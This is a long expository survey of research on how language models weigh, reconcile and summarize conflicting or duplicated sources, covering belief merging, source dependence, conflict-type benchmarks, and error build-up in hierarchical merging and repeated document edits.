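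The medical results were less encouraging. The program used a majority vote of the trials as its target and abstained if no candidate summary matched that vote. GPT-4 produced no summary for 45% of the reviews, while its F1 score on the rest rose only to 0.653 and its accuracy stayed at 64%. RobotReviewer supplied both the target and the check, so its errors affected both.

The method also requires someone to decide in advance which property matters and to have a classifier for it. For example, a summary chosen for its overall sentiment can still misreport what critics thought of the acting.

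### Merging opinions before writing

The method of Aghaebe and colleagues, belief merging, handles several aspects at once. It works as follows for film reviews:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and extracts the critic's opinion on up to seven aspects, such as plot, performances and pacing.
2. A program considers every possible combined position, which calls each aspect either good (1) or bad (0). It chooses the position with the smallest total distance from the critics. If several positions tie, it averages them.
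3. A second language model turns the result into sentences and then into a summary. It does not see the reviews.

Write $c_{ij}$ for critic $i$'s score on aspect $j$, between 0 and 1, and $w_j$ for the value of that aspect in the combined position. The total distance is

$$D(w) = \sum_i \sum_j |w_j - c_{ij}|,$$

leaving out any aspect that a critic does not mention. Here is an invented example with five reviewers and three aspects:

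| | Plot | Performances | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer 5 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Distance if the position is "good" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance if the position is "bad" | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Merged value** | **1** | **1** | **0.5** |

There are eight possible positions. "Good plot, good performances, good pacing" has a total distance of 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and so does the same position with bad pacing. Every other position has a distance of at least 5. Averaging the two closest positions gives 0.5 for pacing.

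Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but the procedure in their appendix gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect. The total distance is the sum of a separate term for each aspect, and no rule links the aspects, so the program can minimize each term separately. Calling the plot good adds one point to the distance for every critic who disliked it, and calling it bad adds one point for every critic who liked it, so the program chooses the majority's view. With graded scores, an aspect comes out as good if its average score is above 0.5.

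The general theory allows for other outcomes through two options that the experiments did not use. A constraint could rule out some combinations, such as a film that succeeds overall with a bad plot and a bad script. The program could also minimize the distance to the most distant critic instead of the sum of the distances to all critics.

As a result, the merged values lose most of the information about balance. The plot, which three of the five reviewers liked, and the performances, which all five praised, both get the value 1. The model that writes the summary cannot report that two reviewers disliked the plot, because that information is not in its input. Plain averages, 0.6 and 1, would have kept the difference.

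### How well belief merging worked

Aghaebe and colleagues compared belief merging with a single prompt that gave the model all the reviews and asked it to synthesize them. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on contrast and prevalence. Contrast is how clearly a summary expresses disagreement between reviewers, and prevalence is how well it reflects the number of reviewers who hold each opinion.

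| Model | Coverage: one prompt | Coverage: merging | Contrast: one prompt | Contrast: merging | Prevalence: one prompt | Prevalence: merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |

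GPT-5 did better without merging on all three measures, and the Qwen models did about equally well either way. Only the Llama models gained much from merging. In the paper's sample outputs for one film, both Llama models responded to the single prompt with programming instructions instead of a summary. Films in this dataset averaged 94 reviews, and with belief merging the small models did not have to read them, because the much larger Qwen2.5-72B had already done so. The gain therefore does not show that a small model can weigh opinions well if it has the right formula.

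The scores for contrast and prevalence are surprisingly high, given that the writer of the summaries could not see how the critics had split. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts between aspects rather than disagreements between critics. In the paper's sample outputs, the merged summaries mostly contrast strong performances with a weak plot and don't mention critics who disagreed about either.

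Another option is to tell the model writing the summary how often each opinion occurs. In *REFER* (2025), one prompt has a model work out these frequencies, a second produces a summary, a third compares the summary with the frequencies, and a fourth corrects it. This preserves the difference between 3–2 and 5–0 splits in opinion. Aghaebe and colleagues note that smaller models may struggle with the counting.

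### Sources of unequal quality

All these methods, as applied to films, give every critic the same weight. That is right for finding out what critics thought but wrong for finding out whether a drug works, because a large, careful trial is better evidence than a small, careless one. A standard meta-analysis weights each trial by the inverse of its variance, so a trial with 400 patients counts for about four times as much as a similar one with 100. Reviewers also judge a trial's quality by how it assigned its patients and whether it reported all its results.

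Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models make such judgments. They took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies that the experts had used. The best model, DeepSeek V3, reached the experts' conclusion on 62% of the questions. It did so 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to that conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models are not skeptical enough of weak studies. A prompt that asked the models to grade the evidence did not remove the pattern. (The section on research synthesis covers newer models.)

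Part of that gap has other causes. DeepSeek V3 decided which conclusion each study supported, so if it misread the studies, the question counted as one where the sources disagreed with the experts. Pooling trials can also produce a conclusion that no single trial supports, for example when each trial is too small to show a significant effect. A model that fails on such a question may have trouble with statistics rather than with judging the quality of evidence.

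### Copies and shared origins

Counting also fails when sources copy one another. If other outlets reprint Monday's death toll for the depot fire, the figure still has only one origin. A system like Guan's would nevertheless give it more weight, because it treats a claim's appearance in several documents as a sign of importance.

Such copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-duplicates and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they labeled were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated content. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection's articles.

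They then tested whether models mistake copies for confirmation. They showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge to rely on, and asked whether each claim was true. The reports came from different invented outlets. In some versions, a note explained that all the reports were reprints or rewrites of a single story. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims:

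| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two small models ignored the note and treated copies as confirmation, although three reprints are no better evidence than one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept significantly more claims with three copies than with one report, but it accepted all the claims when the reports used different words. Accepting a claim was not an error in itself, because the models could not tell the false claims from true ones.

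Other studies also suggest that models discount repetition mainly when it is obvious. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models give exact repetitions much less weight than new messages. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that several paraphrases of one argument can outweigh distinct supporting documents. But even plain repetition has an effect when sources conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models normally favored government sources over social media, but repeating the social media source's information reversed that preference.

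Removing copied reports before the model reads the sources helps if software can detect them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and kept only one report from each group of detected copies. This cut the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted from at least 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Rewriting makes copies much harder to detect. A basic detector that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites produced by three language models. A second detector, which checks whether a report adds new names, caught most of these rewrites but recognized only 17% of real articles derived from a shared source. Metales and colleagues have no solution for outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other's text.

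### Knowing that sources are related is not enough

Dependence between sources can be harder to see in research, where two papers from one clinical trial may have different authors, titles and results. The Cochrane Handbook tells reviewers to link such papers and treat them as one study, while keeping the useful information from each.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. Ten times out of ten, the model correctly identified which of two further papers came from an independent trial. But when it received the later paper from the same trial in separate calls and had to assess the evidence as a whole, it marked that paper as independent corroboration five times out of five. The same happened with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

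Krishna and colleagues then added study identifiers and an instruction to combine the evidence by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time. These are only a few selected medical questions, but they show that a model that can identify related papers may not use that knowledge when it weighs them.

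Treating every group of related sources as one can also be wrong, because two papers from one trial may contain different evidence. The formula for a panel of judges with shared errors applies to sources too. By that formula, three reports are equivalent to 3 independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 1 if they are exact copies.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether models can apply such a discount. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that issued three reports each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.70 independent reports (slightly less than the formula gives, because the reports are yes-or-no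 answers). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64 and counted three exact copies as 2.9 reports.

An instruction to use only one report per source reduced Haiku's errors when the reports were copies but increased them when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction precisely, so their answers got worse when the reports were independent because they discarded real evidence. The best models can therefore do the arithmetic if they are given a number for how dependent the sources are, but real documents rarely include one.

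### What a defensible weighting needs

How much weight each source should get depends on the question. A summary of critics' opinions should give every critic equal weight, however perceptive, and count a review once even if several newspapers print it. A summary may also need to include opinions that few people hold. For example, a summary of a public consultation may have to report an objection that only one person raised.

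If the question is what happened or whether a treatment works, each report's weight should reflect where it got its information, how much it adds to other reports with the same origin, and how reliable its method is. Whoever sets the weights should choose the criteria for reliability before seeing which conclusion those criteria favor, because it is easy to find faults in studies that contradict a preferred conclusion. How much the reports depend on one another will often be a guess, so the same person should also test whether the conclusion holds under other plausible estimates. Readers can check this only if the output shows the weights or at least explains them, for example by noting that four of the five reports repeat one agency story.

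A weighted mean also makes sense only for some values, such as how favorable a review is or how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Weighting the two death counts from the depot fire equally would give 38.5, which no source reports and which cannot be true.

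## Conflicting sources: when to resolve and when to report

A model that finds two death tolls for a depot fire has to pick one figure or give both. The better choice depends on why the figures differ.

Under Guan's strict definition, two documents conflict only if they give mutually exclusive values for one attribute of one event. Many differences between sources do not meet this standard. The examples below come from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

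| The sources differ in | Example | Why it is not a strict conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | The Titanic sailed in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912". | One date is more precise than the other. |
| Date | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage. | The number has changed over time. |
| Definition | The biggest airport is in Saudi Arabia or in Atlanta. | The first covers the most land, and the second handles the most passengers. |
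| Opinion | Unlimited vacation is good or bad for employees. | The question has no single correct value. |

Report B's death toll may update Report A's rather than contradict it. Report A gives Monday's count and Report B gives Tuesday's, so both can be right if rescuers found more bodies overnight. The dates make this likely but do not prove it. The ministry might also be counting people who died in hospital, in which case the two reports would define the toll differently.

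A later date does not settle the dispute over the cause, because nothing suggests that the company has changed its mind. The company blames a valve, while the ministry treats the cause as unknown. They disagree about whether anyone has established the cause, although both statements could be true, since a valve may have caused the fire while investigators are still at work. The trade union contradicts neither, but its statement that workers had reported the valve twice matters for who is to blame.

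### What each type of conflict calls for

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark, CONFLICTS, to test whether models respond appropriately to each type of conflict. In each case, a user asks a question, a search engine returns several web pages, and the model answers from them.

| Type | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without adding doubt. | 161 |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate. | 115 |
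| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Describe the disagreement and summarize each side neutrally. | 115 |
| Outdated information | Prefer the newest source. Mentioning older figures is optional. | 62 |
| Misinformation | Ignore the false source and answer from reliable ones. | 5 |

The 458 questions come from existing datasets, and each has about nine search results. The researchers took a long passage from every page, because short search snippets can create false conflicts. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates from 1933 to 1955, but the full articles showed that these referred to different events in the company's history. Two annotators labeled each question separately and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts do not measure how common each type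 is on the web.

With a plain prompt, models gave the expected kind of answer to 59% to 68% of the questions. Telling them the correct type raised this by an average of 24 points. If they had to work out the type first and then answer, the gain was 9 points, partly because even the best model identified the type correctly only 65% of the time. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode:

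| Type | Plain prompt | Model names the type first | Model is told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Almost all of the gain from naming the type of conflict came from conflicting opinions, where the share of suitable answers doubled. With the plain prompt, the model often presented only one side, or presented several but strongly favored one. Checking whether the sources supported each sentence would not have revealed this problem, because they supported 96% of the sentences.

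Looking for conflict may also make a model slightly worse at questions that have none. The score on these questions fell by almost four points, or about six answers. The researchers read 40 of the model's failures and found that it often hedged on questions with a clear answer. If every paragraph says "sources differ", readers will stop noticing it.

These rules suit readers who want an answer better than readers who want to know what a set of documents contains. For outdated information and misinformation, they let the model drop a source's figure without telling the reader. *ConflictRAG* (2026) also handles conflicts by type, but its rule for outdated information is to lead with the latest source and note how the figure has changed, which takes a few more words but doesn't hide the older figure.

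### Can models tell which source is right?

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) separates three things a model may do when its documents disagree: notice the disagreement, choose a source, and tell the user. A model needs to be good at choosing sources if it does not tell the user that they disagree.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested this with sources of different kinds. Their benchmark, ConflictQA, combines passages of text with entries from a knowledge graph, which is a database of short facts such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). For 802 of the questions, either source is enough to find the answer. The researchers put a plausible false answer into one of the two and warned the models that the evidence might conflict. The table shows how often four of the twelve models gave exactly the right answer:

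| Model | Sources agree | Database is false | Text is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

All twelve models did worse when the database was false than when the text was false, so they seem to rely too much on short, definite statements. Asking them to reason step by step helped eleven of the twelve when the database was false, but it made some of the weaker models less accurate when the text was false. In one example, the text wrongly said that Nixon died in Los Angeles. GPT-4o described the text as more reliable because of its "detailed context", but false accounts can be just as detailed as true ones.

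The low scores partly reflect how the test works. Nothing in the evidence shows which source is false, so a model has little to rely on except its memory. The scoring also penalizes models for reporting both sides of a conflict. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o answered the Nixon question with both cities. Such an answer describes the evidence accurately, but it scores 0 on exact match and 2/3 on F1, which gives partial credit. GPT-5.1's F1 score with a false database was 46.7%, almost 15 points above its exact-match score. If answers listing one right and one wrong candidate accounted for the whole difference, they would make up about 22% of its answers.

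Zhao and colleagues also propose a two-stage method called XoT. The model first lists every candidate answer with a short explanation, then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. For GPT-4o, this raised the share of exact answers from 32.7% to 43.1% when the database was false, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false. For a summary, the list from the first stage may be more useful than the final choice. However, the XoT prompt has the model leave sources out of its explanations, so anyone who wanted to publish the list would have to change the prompt.

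There is also a theoretical reason to doubt any fixed rule for choosing. Suppose two reports conflict, one of them is right, and the newer one is right in a share $\pi$ of such cases. Always believing the newer report gives an accuracy of $\pi$, and always believing the older one gives $1-\pi$. Someone who knows $\pi$ can do as well as the better of the two,

$$\max(\pi,\ 1-\pi),$$

so each fixed rule falls short on one side of $\pi = 1/2$. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a more general result of this kind for conflicts between a document and a model's own memory. They also show that the size of a disagreement carries no information about which side is right. To choose well, a model needs evidence about each source and an estimate of how often sources like it are right.

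Training can make models better at refusing when the documents cannot support an answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on about 900 examples to judge each document in writing, name the type of conflict using the five types from CONFLICTS, and then answer or refuse. The models' F1 score for refusing rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83.

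The gains in handling disagreement were smaller. With the longest and shortest prompts, the share of answers that suited the type of conflict rose by about five points on average, but it fell in one of the eight comparisons. The judges who scored these answers agreed only moderately with people. Telling the trained models the correct conflict type added just 1.3 points. The training mainly taught the models to recognize when the evidence is too thin to answer, rather than what to do when good sources disagree.

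### How often summaries show disagreement

A question answering test directs the model to a particular fact, while a summary has to cover many facts without the model being told which are in dispute. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseSumm, a set of 245 news stories with ten articles each. GPT-3.5 wrote questions that many of the articles answered in different ways, extracted the answers, and filtered out bad ones. A smaller model grouped similar answers, and people checked the results. On average, each story has 2.5 questions and each question has 3.4 different answers.

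Human judges found that the articles supported 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries, but that the summaries covered only 37% of the different answers in the articles. Coverage was low partly because GPT-4's short input limit meant it saw only five sentences from each article. But a version of GPT-3.5 that could read all the articles in full covered only 36%. Across the models tested, answers found in many articles were more likely to appear in the summary, so minority views were the most likely to be left out.

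By 2025, coverage was higher but still incomplete. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of questions that a summary answered correctly, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 37%. The paper compared a single prompt with a method that extracts key points from each article, selects a varied set, and has the model rewrite them as a summary.

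| Model | Single prompt | Varied key points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.3% | 36.5% |

The selection step uses a determinantal point process, a statistical model that favors sets of dissimilar items. In the simplest version, the probability of picking two points with similarity $s$ is proportional to

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2,$$

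which is close to zero for near-duplicates. This works well for views that differ in subject, such as the cost of a policy and its fairness. It may work badly for strict conflicts, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" are so similar in wording that the method could treat one as a copy of the other and drop it.

Most of the differences in DiverseSumm are not strict conflicts. For example, two articles give different but compatible answers to a question about the effects of insulin prices. One says that a legal price cap would help millions of people, and the other says that high prices hurt patients on fixed incomes. Guan therefore counted strict conflicts separately across all 245 stories, and treated a conflict as "surfaced" only if the summary stated both sides and credited each to a document that makes the claim.

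| System | Conflicts surfaced |
|---|---|
| CAMS, which builds summaries from claims with recorded sources | 61% |
| Attribute First, then Generate, which selects passages before writing | 22% |
| One prompt | 18% |

Adding unrelated claims to a summary cannot raise this score, because the denominator is the number of conflicts in the sources. However, CAMS is built to show both sides of every conflict it selects, while the single prompt asked only for a summary with citations. Part of the gap may come from this difference in instructions rather than from the method. Guan also reports that CAMS credited each side to its source with 73% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that already requires correct credit.

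Newer models also miss conflicts. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took sets of legal documents and changed a recurring number in some folders but not in others, creating 73 conflicts. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 then wrote reports on problems in the documents. Working alone, they read both numbers in 50% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16%. These are not the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they weren't told to look for inconsistent numbers, but a lawyer would expect a report on problems to mention such conflicts.

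Dividing the reading among several agents helped only when the same agent saw both conflicting numbers. In those cases, teams flagged 34% of the conflicts, compared with 23% for a single model on the same cases. When different agents saw the two numbers, teams flagged 10% and single models 19%. An agent that has seen only one of the numbers has no reason to think that number is disputed, so it may not include it in its report to the others.

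Ordinary support scores will not reveal any of this. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that does. It splits an answer into claims and counts the documents that support each claim, $D^+$, and those that contradict it, $D^-$. The first score is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The second is the average over all claims of

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}.$$

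Lower scores are better for both measures. The sentence "Forty-seven people died in a fire at a depot" contains two claims. All three reports support the claim about the fire. Report B supports the death toll, but Report A contradicts it. The first score is therefore 1/2 and the second is 1/4.

On 100 contested questions, 50% to 56% of the claims made by three recent models were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Prompts that asked for balance changed this share by at most two percentage points. The figures may overstate the problem, because a correctly attributed claim will count as a conflict if the first step of the evaluation turns "the ministry counted 47 dead" into "47 people died".

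### Methods that keep disagreement visible

One approach is to question each document separately. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, modeled their system on a panel discussion. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?" in four steps:

1. A model plans the topics, such as tuition costs and job prospects.
2. A moderator model decides which documents are relevant to each topic and writes a separate question for each of them.
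3. For each document, a "speaker" model finds the relevant passages and lists the facts that favor "yes" and "no".
4. The system collects these facts in an outline, with their sources, and a model turns the outline into a summary.

In the third step of MoDS, each speaker reads only its own document, so no document can crowd out another. On 183 debate questions with about ten documents each, MoDS summaries cited 87% of the documents, while summaries from a single prompt cited 59%. Individual paragraphs cited 61% and 28% of the documents, respectively. All the systems used the same version of GPT-4 and wrote summaries of about the same length. In a test, 76 readers rated the MoDS summaries as more balanced and about as easy to read.

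MoDS aims to give each side equal space. This did little harm in the test because the debate sources are fairly evenly split, but equal space would misrepresent a set in which eight of ten documents supported one side. The researchers also excluded questions like "Is the earth flat?", where the two sides are not equally valid. The speakers answer only what the moderator asks, so if the moderator doesn't ask about a number on which two documents disagree, that number can be left out, as happened in the legal reports.

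A simpler approach is to tell the model to keep the conflict in its output. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) studied how different language editions of Wikipedia describe the same events. The editions cite few of the same sources. For example, the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on a 1330 battle between Wallachia and Hungary shared only 2 of 119 citations.

They then asked a model to merge the Romanian and Turkish accounts of Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman army in 1462. The attack was a victory in one account and a failed assassination in the other. The model received one of four prompts, along with conflicting claims extracted from the articles in an earlier step. Another model scored the results from 0 to 1.

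| Prompt | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and state who claims what | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, the model often adopted one side's version. The last prompt's perfect score means less than it seems to, because that prompt asks the model to report the conflict and credit each side, which is how the study defines neutrality. The experiment also covers only one event. The more useful result is that all three fuller prompts worked, even though two of them did not mention conflict.

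This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that asking for balance hardly helps. The two studies use different measures, but the difference in input may matter too. In the Wikipedia study, the model was given claims already known to conflict, so it only had to report them. A model that starts from whole documents has to find the conflicts first, and an instruction to be balanced does not identify them.

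### The argument for always reporting a conflict

*Hidden Commitment* objects to silent choices because they present one contested source as if it were settled fact. Spelled out in full, the argument for always reporting a conflict has five premises:

1. People read a merged text instead of its sources, so they depend on it to learn whether the sources agree.
2. If the text gives one answer and mentions no other, they will assume that the sources contain no other.
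3. When the sources conflict, this assumption is false.
4. Models often choose the wrong source, and a reader who does not know about the conflict has no reason to check.
5. Mentioning the conflict costs only a few words.

The first three premises do not depend on how well models choose. Even a model that always gave the correct death toll would mislead readers about the reports if it left out the other figure. The first premise is weaker when someone asks a search engine a factual question, because they may not care what the sources contain. The second premise fails for differences in detail, since a reader who sees "April 1912" does not conclude that no source gave the day.

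ConflictQA supports the fourth premise well, at least where the evidence contains no clue about which source to trust. Real documents often contain such clues, including dates and named authorities. The fifth premise is the weakest. Fifty long documents may contain hundreds of small discrepancies, and a summary that listed them all would bury the few that matter. Mentioning a conflict can also mislead people.

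### False balance, old figures and planted documents

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. Its example is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning it. According to the paper, the error arises when journalists let both sides speak on matters of fact, as they rightly do on matters of opinion. It also cites evidence that false claims can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies them, so an accurate report of a conflict can still do harm.

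Pressure from users does not seem to push models toward false balance. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models retreated from the scientific consensus when users expressed skepticism, and one asserted it about three times as often. The choice of sources may be a bigger risk. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), a chatbot given fringe science papers to draw on produced misleading answers that looked knowledgeable. A rule about reporting conflicts cannot help if all the sources are wrong in the same way, because they do not conflict.

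Outdated sources are easier to deal with. One of the good answers in CONFLICTS reports 279 visitors to the International Space Station as of March 2024 and adds that an older figure, from May 2022, was 258. The dates explain the difference, so it would be misleading to write that the sources disagree, as if this were a controversy.

Planted misinformation is a harder test. If a model reports every conflict, anyone who can add a false document to the sources can make a settled fact look doubtful. But a model that silently chooses one answer may do worse. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents a set of truthful business records and added one ordinary-looking document with a false answer. The added document made the agents much less reliable, because they did not consistently check the records when a ready-made answer was available. If an agent reports only the planted answer, readers will not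 learn that the records contradict it.

### Reporting a conflict and judging it

Most of these objections apply to reporting a conflict as if both sides were equal. A model can instead report it and say which side has better support, and why:

> The fire killed 47 people, according to the ministry's count on Tuesday. A report on Monday gave 30, probably because the count was not yet complete. The company blames a valve, but the cause is still under investigation.

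This version gives a clear answer to readers who want only the death toll. It also gives the reason for preferring 47, so a reader who knows that the ministry's count is unreliable can disagree. If the model has chosen wrongly, the right figure is still on the page. The same approach works for a planted document if the summary describes the evidence on each side, for example by saying that one figure comes from an unsigned memo and the other from the company's accounts.

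A model should not pick a side when the question has no correct answer. For contested opinions, the CONFLICTS annotators expected a neutral summary, and an answer that strongly favored one side counted as a failure. CONFLICTS includes contradictory research findings in the same category, but a neutral summary of them can create false balance if one study is much stronger than the other. In that case, the model should describe the difference in quality.

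Some conflicts are still not worth a reader's time, and a few false claims may do more harm than good even with a correction beside them. A model can leave these out of the summary without hiding them if it records them elsewhere. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) instructs agents to log each conflict before they resolve it. If the log is available with the summary, an editor can check which conflicts the model left out and put one back.

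## Errors that build up over repeated merging

When sources are too long for a model to read at once, or a task is too long for one model to do alone, the work is done in stages, and most stages use only the previous stage's output. For example, a model summarizes a long court file in parts and then summarizes those summaries. In a deep research system, agents that read web pages pass notes to the agent that writes the report. An office worker may ask a model to edit the same file twenty times, and a person who supervises AI agents may read only summaries of their logs.

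Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the usual method for long texts:

1. Software splits the text into chunks, each 8,000 tokens long in their tests.
2. A model summarizes each chunk.
3. Software joins neighboring summaries up to a length limit, and the model summarizes the joined text.
4. The third step repeats until one summary remains.

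The court files in the tests averaged 156,000 tokens, or about 20 chunks. If the summary of a chunk leaves out a fact or gets it wrong, later steps cannot correct the error because they do not receive the original chunk.

How many times a text is rewritten depends on the order of merging. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares merging texts one after another with merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Merging 64 reports one after another rewrites the first report 63 times, while merging them in pairs rewrites each report only six times.

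### How small losses add up

Suppose that each rewrite keeps a share $r$ of the claims that ought to survive, and that the losses at different steps are independent. After $n$ rewrites, the share left is $r^n$. For $r = 0.97$ and 20 rewrites,

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

A step that keeps 97% looks safe on its own, but 20 of them lose almost half of the claims.

At the same rate, merging the 64 reports in pairs keeps 83% of each report's claims. Merging them one after another keeps 43% on average, ranging from 15% of the first report's claims to 97% of the last's. The final text would therefore overrepresent later reports even if every merge treated its two inputs alike.

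### Documents that models edit again and again

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up in practice. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and "distractor" files, which are on the same topic but are not needed for the tasks.

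Every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one environment, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers need no reference answers. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions.

After each round trip, a program extracts the content of the document and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, while changing it to 800 grams costs a lot. These are the scores for six of the 19 models:

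| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can be misleading. Results also varied by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 fields.

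Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly changed it. Deletions accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by the two Claude 4.6 models. Changed content is harder to notice than deleted content because the document does not get shorter.

Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores:

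| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Tools for handling files and running code | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The two rows on document size come from a separate test in five fields, without distractors. Distractor files and longer documents did little harm at first and much more by the end. All four models tested with tools did worse with them, by an average of six points, even though a model that can search and replace need not rewrite the whole file. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much input, and they mostly wrote out the files themselves instead of editing them with code.

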